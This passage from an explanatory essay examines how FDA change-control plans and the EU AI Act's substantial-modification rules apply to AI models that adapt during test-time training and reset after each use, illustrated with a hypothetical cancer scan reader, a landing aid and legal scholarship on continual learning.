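The length of an episode also matters. If the scan reader reset its weights only at midnight, the same scan could get different readings in the morning and the afternoon. A doctor would be unlikely to agree if the company argued that the true input is the whole day's scans in order. The company could much more credibly call the model "locked" if the weights were reset after every scan.

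The FDA contrasted locked algorithms with adaptive ones, which change their behaviour through "a defined learning process". It divided this process into learning, when the algorithm works out how to change, and updating, when the company deploys the new version. After an update, the same input may produce a different output. The scan reader has a defined learning process, but its January and June versions are the same. A strict regulator could still count every set of adapted weights θ' as a new version, deployed for one patient.

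Neither wording of "locked" is binding on a company, because the FDA issued the paper for discussion. The FDA also described a spectrum from locked to continuously learning software rather than two separate classes.

### Approving changes in advance

The 2019 paper also proposed a predetermined change control plan, which would let devices change after sale. One part of the plan describes what the company expects to change, which the FDA compared to drawing a region around the original device. The other describes how the company will make and test each change. If a later change stays within an approved plan, the company records it and doesn't have to apply again.

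A company whose plan covers changes to software that helps manage healing scars could not use the plan to turn the software into a detector for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, because the risk to patients would be far greater.

The FDA turned the proposal into draft guidance in April 2023 and final guidance in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, their likely impact, and the methods for developing, validating and introducing them. The FDA reviews the plan with the application to sell the device.

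The scan reader may not need such a plan for its daily adaptations. The FDA could treat adaptation as part of how the device works and review it in the original application, like any other step in the calculation. Adapting to a new patient's scan would then not count as modifying the device.

The FDA could instead treat every θ' as a modification. At 300 scans a day, the company would make more than 100,000 modifications a year, and it could not run a clinical study for each. It would have to validate the procedure that produces θ' in advance on a large set of scans, and perhaps add an automatic check before each reading. The company would therefore need much the same evidence whether or not the FDA counted each θ' as a modification, and tests of the frozen θ0 would not provide it.

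A plan would be more useful for changes that outlast a reset. The company might retrain θ0 every year on new scans, or raise the number of gradient steps from five to ten. Either would change the fixed procedure, so the January and June readings might no longer match. The company could list such changes in its plan, along with the tests each new version must pass.

New scanners are a harder case. In the 2019 paper, making software work with scanners from additional manufacturers counts as a change to the device's inputs. The scan reader might adapt to an unfamiliar scanner without anyone at the company changing the software, and the reset would then erase the adaptation from the weights. But the company would still need evidence from that scanner before telling hospitals that the scan reader works with it.

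### The EU test for a substantial modification

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Before selling such a system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets these requirements. The scan reader would be high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it.

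If someone later makes a "substantial modification" to a system, the AI Act treats the result as a new system that needs a new assessment. CERRE, a think tank whose corporate members include Apple and Microsoft, sets out the Article 3(23) definition in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes its intended purpose.

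The EU AI Act has a specific rule for systems that "continue to learn" after they go on sale. Under *Article 43*, changes to such a system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" and adds that the first assessment must have covered the changes.

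Nobody has settled whether a resetting program "continues to learn". It learns from every scan, but each reset erases what it learned. The answer may make little difference to whether the company needs a new assessment. If the program doesn't continue to learn, its daily adaptations are part of the system as assessed. If it does, the company can use the exception. Either way, the company has to describe the adaptation in its original documents.

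It is less clear how exact that description has to be. The company can state the learning rate, the number of steps and the data for each update, but it can't list the weights that a future patient's scan will produce. CERRE reads the exception as allowing changes that stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. The company might promise that the adapting program will find at least 92 per cent of cancers in each patient group. Each adapted model gives only one reading, so the company could check this only across many patients, and doctors may not learn the true diagnoses for months.

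A scan reader that never resets can qualify for the same exception, so resetting has no direct advantage under the Act. It helps in practice because the company only has to predict the effect of adapting to one patient, rather than to 100,000 in a row.

### Changes that a reset doesn't excuse

A company might add test-time training to a frozen scan reader after it was approved. It could truthfully say that θ0 had not changed, but the readings would now come from θ'. If the first assessment didn't cover adaptation, the change could affect accuracy and so require a new assessment. Adaptation could also let attackers influence the weights through a doctored scan. CERRE suggests that regulators could borrow a test from draft guidance on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which considers whether a software update makes new attacks possible. By that standard, adding adaptation looks like a substantial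 change even with a perfect reset.

A hospital could cause a similar problem by changing a setting. CERRE discusses a retailer that uses the vendor's controls to change how hiring software scores candidates. The code and training data stay the same, but the risks may change, and CERRE leaves open whether the retailer's change is substantial. The number of gradient steps could be such a setting, and Antonelli and colleagues' experiments showed that one extra step can make a large difference.

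If the hospital's change were substantial, the hospital would legally become the provider and take on the provider's duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act, would then require the original company to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the company clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one, but that exemption is of little use to a company whose scan reader is high-risk from the start. It is simpler for the company to prevent customers from changing the setting.

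In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital connects three programs. One estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and the other two use the estimate to advise on anaesthetic and to set alarms on the ward. The vendor improves the first program under a plan approved in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the estimates now mean something slightly different, so the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the program that sets them.

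The scan reader could cause this kind of problem without any update. If it adapts to each patient, a score of 0.7 may indicate a higher risk of cancer in one patient than in another. A scheduling program that moves everyone above 0.6 to the front of the queue would then treat patients inconsistently. The developer would have to check that scores remain comparable across adaptations.

Article 15 of the European Union's amended Act covers feedback loops in systems that continue to learn. Elsewhere, the Act describes a feedback loop as one in which "data outputs influence inputs for future operations". A reset breaks any loop that runs through the weights. But if the program's reading of a scan goes into the patient's record, and the program receives that record with the next scan, an early mistake can still affect a later reading. If a company successfully argued that its program doesn't "continue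 to learn", it might avoid the rule even though this loop remained.

### Dates, and a test of unchanged design

These high-risk requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's July 2026 amendment delayed them until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and until 2 December 2027 for other listed uses, such as hiring. It did not change the definition of a substantial modification or the exception for systems that learn. An earlier proposal would have removed medical devices from the part of the Act where the high-risk requirements apply directly, but the final compromise kept them there, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains.

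Companies also lack much of the detail they need. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. By October, only one of the planned technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared, the one on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing updated that month.

The amendment adds another test of "unchanged" for products already on sale when the new requirements start. A company can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the system's design "remains unchanged". A significant change to the design ends this grace period.

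There is a good case that the scan reader's design is unchanged, because the design includes the starting weights, the adaptation routine and the reset, and all three stay the same when it reads a scan. The case would be much weaker for a frozen scan reader that gained test-time training after the deadline. Retraining the starting weights, θ0, is harder to judge, because the European Union's explanation doesn't define a significant change or discuss weights. A company might therefore have approval to retrain under a US plan and still be unsure whether retraining would end its grace period in Europe.

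### Aircraft

The AI Act's exception for systems that learn doesn't directly cover aircraft, because it is in Article 43, which is not among the few articles that apply to aviation and some other sectors. According to the European Union's amendment, the European Commission must instead take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. The amendment does not set a separate aviation test for models that learn in service.

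Like the scan reader, a landing aid might adapt to the view from the cockpit and reset after each flight. If engineers replayed a recorded flight, they would get the same outputs every time, so the aid would pass a test based on outputs. It would still violate a rule that required fixed weights in flight. Such a rule would make sense because a reset on the ground comes too late to correct a bad adaptation during landing.

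### Rules that assume a finished model

*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) argues that many laws treat an AI model as a finished product whose abilities are settled when it goes on sale. Under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, for example, some duties depend on how much computing power was used to train the model. If models gain abilities in use, there could eventually be at least as many different models as users, and both training compute and audits done before release would become poorer guides to what a model can do.

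Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, treats "test-time training" as another name for continual learning. A resetting model trains during each task but discards what it learned afterward, so an audit of its whole procedure can stay relevant. The training figure still leaves out whatever the model gains within an episode, which could be considerable if the episode lasts for days.

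Resetting also makes it easier to decide who is responsible for harm. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer who takes effective steps to stop a model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent then uses it for so long that the agent unintentionally causes it to discriminate. The agent knows far less about AI than either company. If the model reset after every client, the agent's earlier cases could not have changed its weights, so any fault would have to come from the starting weights, the adaptation routine or the inputs in that case. The two companies control the weights and the routine, so responsibility would be more likely to fall on the people with the expertise to prevent the harm.

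The FDA's change plans and the AI Act's exception both allow a product to change after approval, which is a good reason to doubt that the law assumes a finished model. Both regulate how the product may change, an approach Wilf-Townsend expects regulators to consider. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's proposal to limit drift would go further in the same direction.

But a company can get approval in advance only for changes it can describe, such as annual retraining on a known kind of scan. It can't predict how thousands of users will shape a model, and the Oxford essay points out that a model shaped this way has no natural boundary between one version and the next. With resets, the company can describe a single procedure and give it a version number.

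The reply also applies only to products that go through an assessment. CERRE points out that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no initial conformity assessment, so there is no approved version to compare it with. If its developer added test-time training with a reset, Article 43 could not be used to decide whether the chatbot had changed. The question would arise only if someone used the chatbot for a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants, and they would then have to get the whole procedure assessed.
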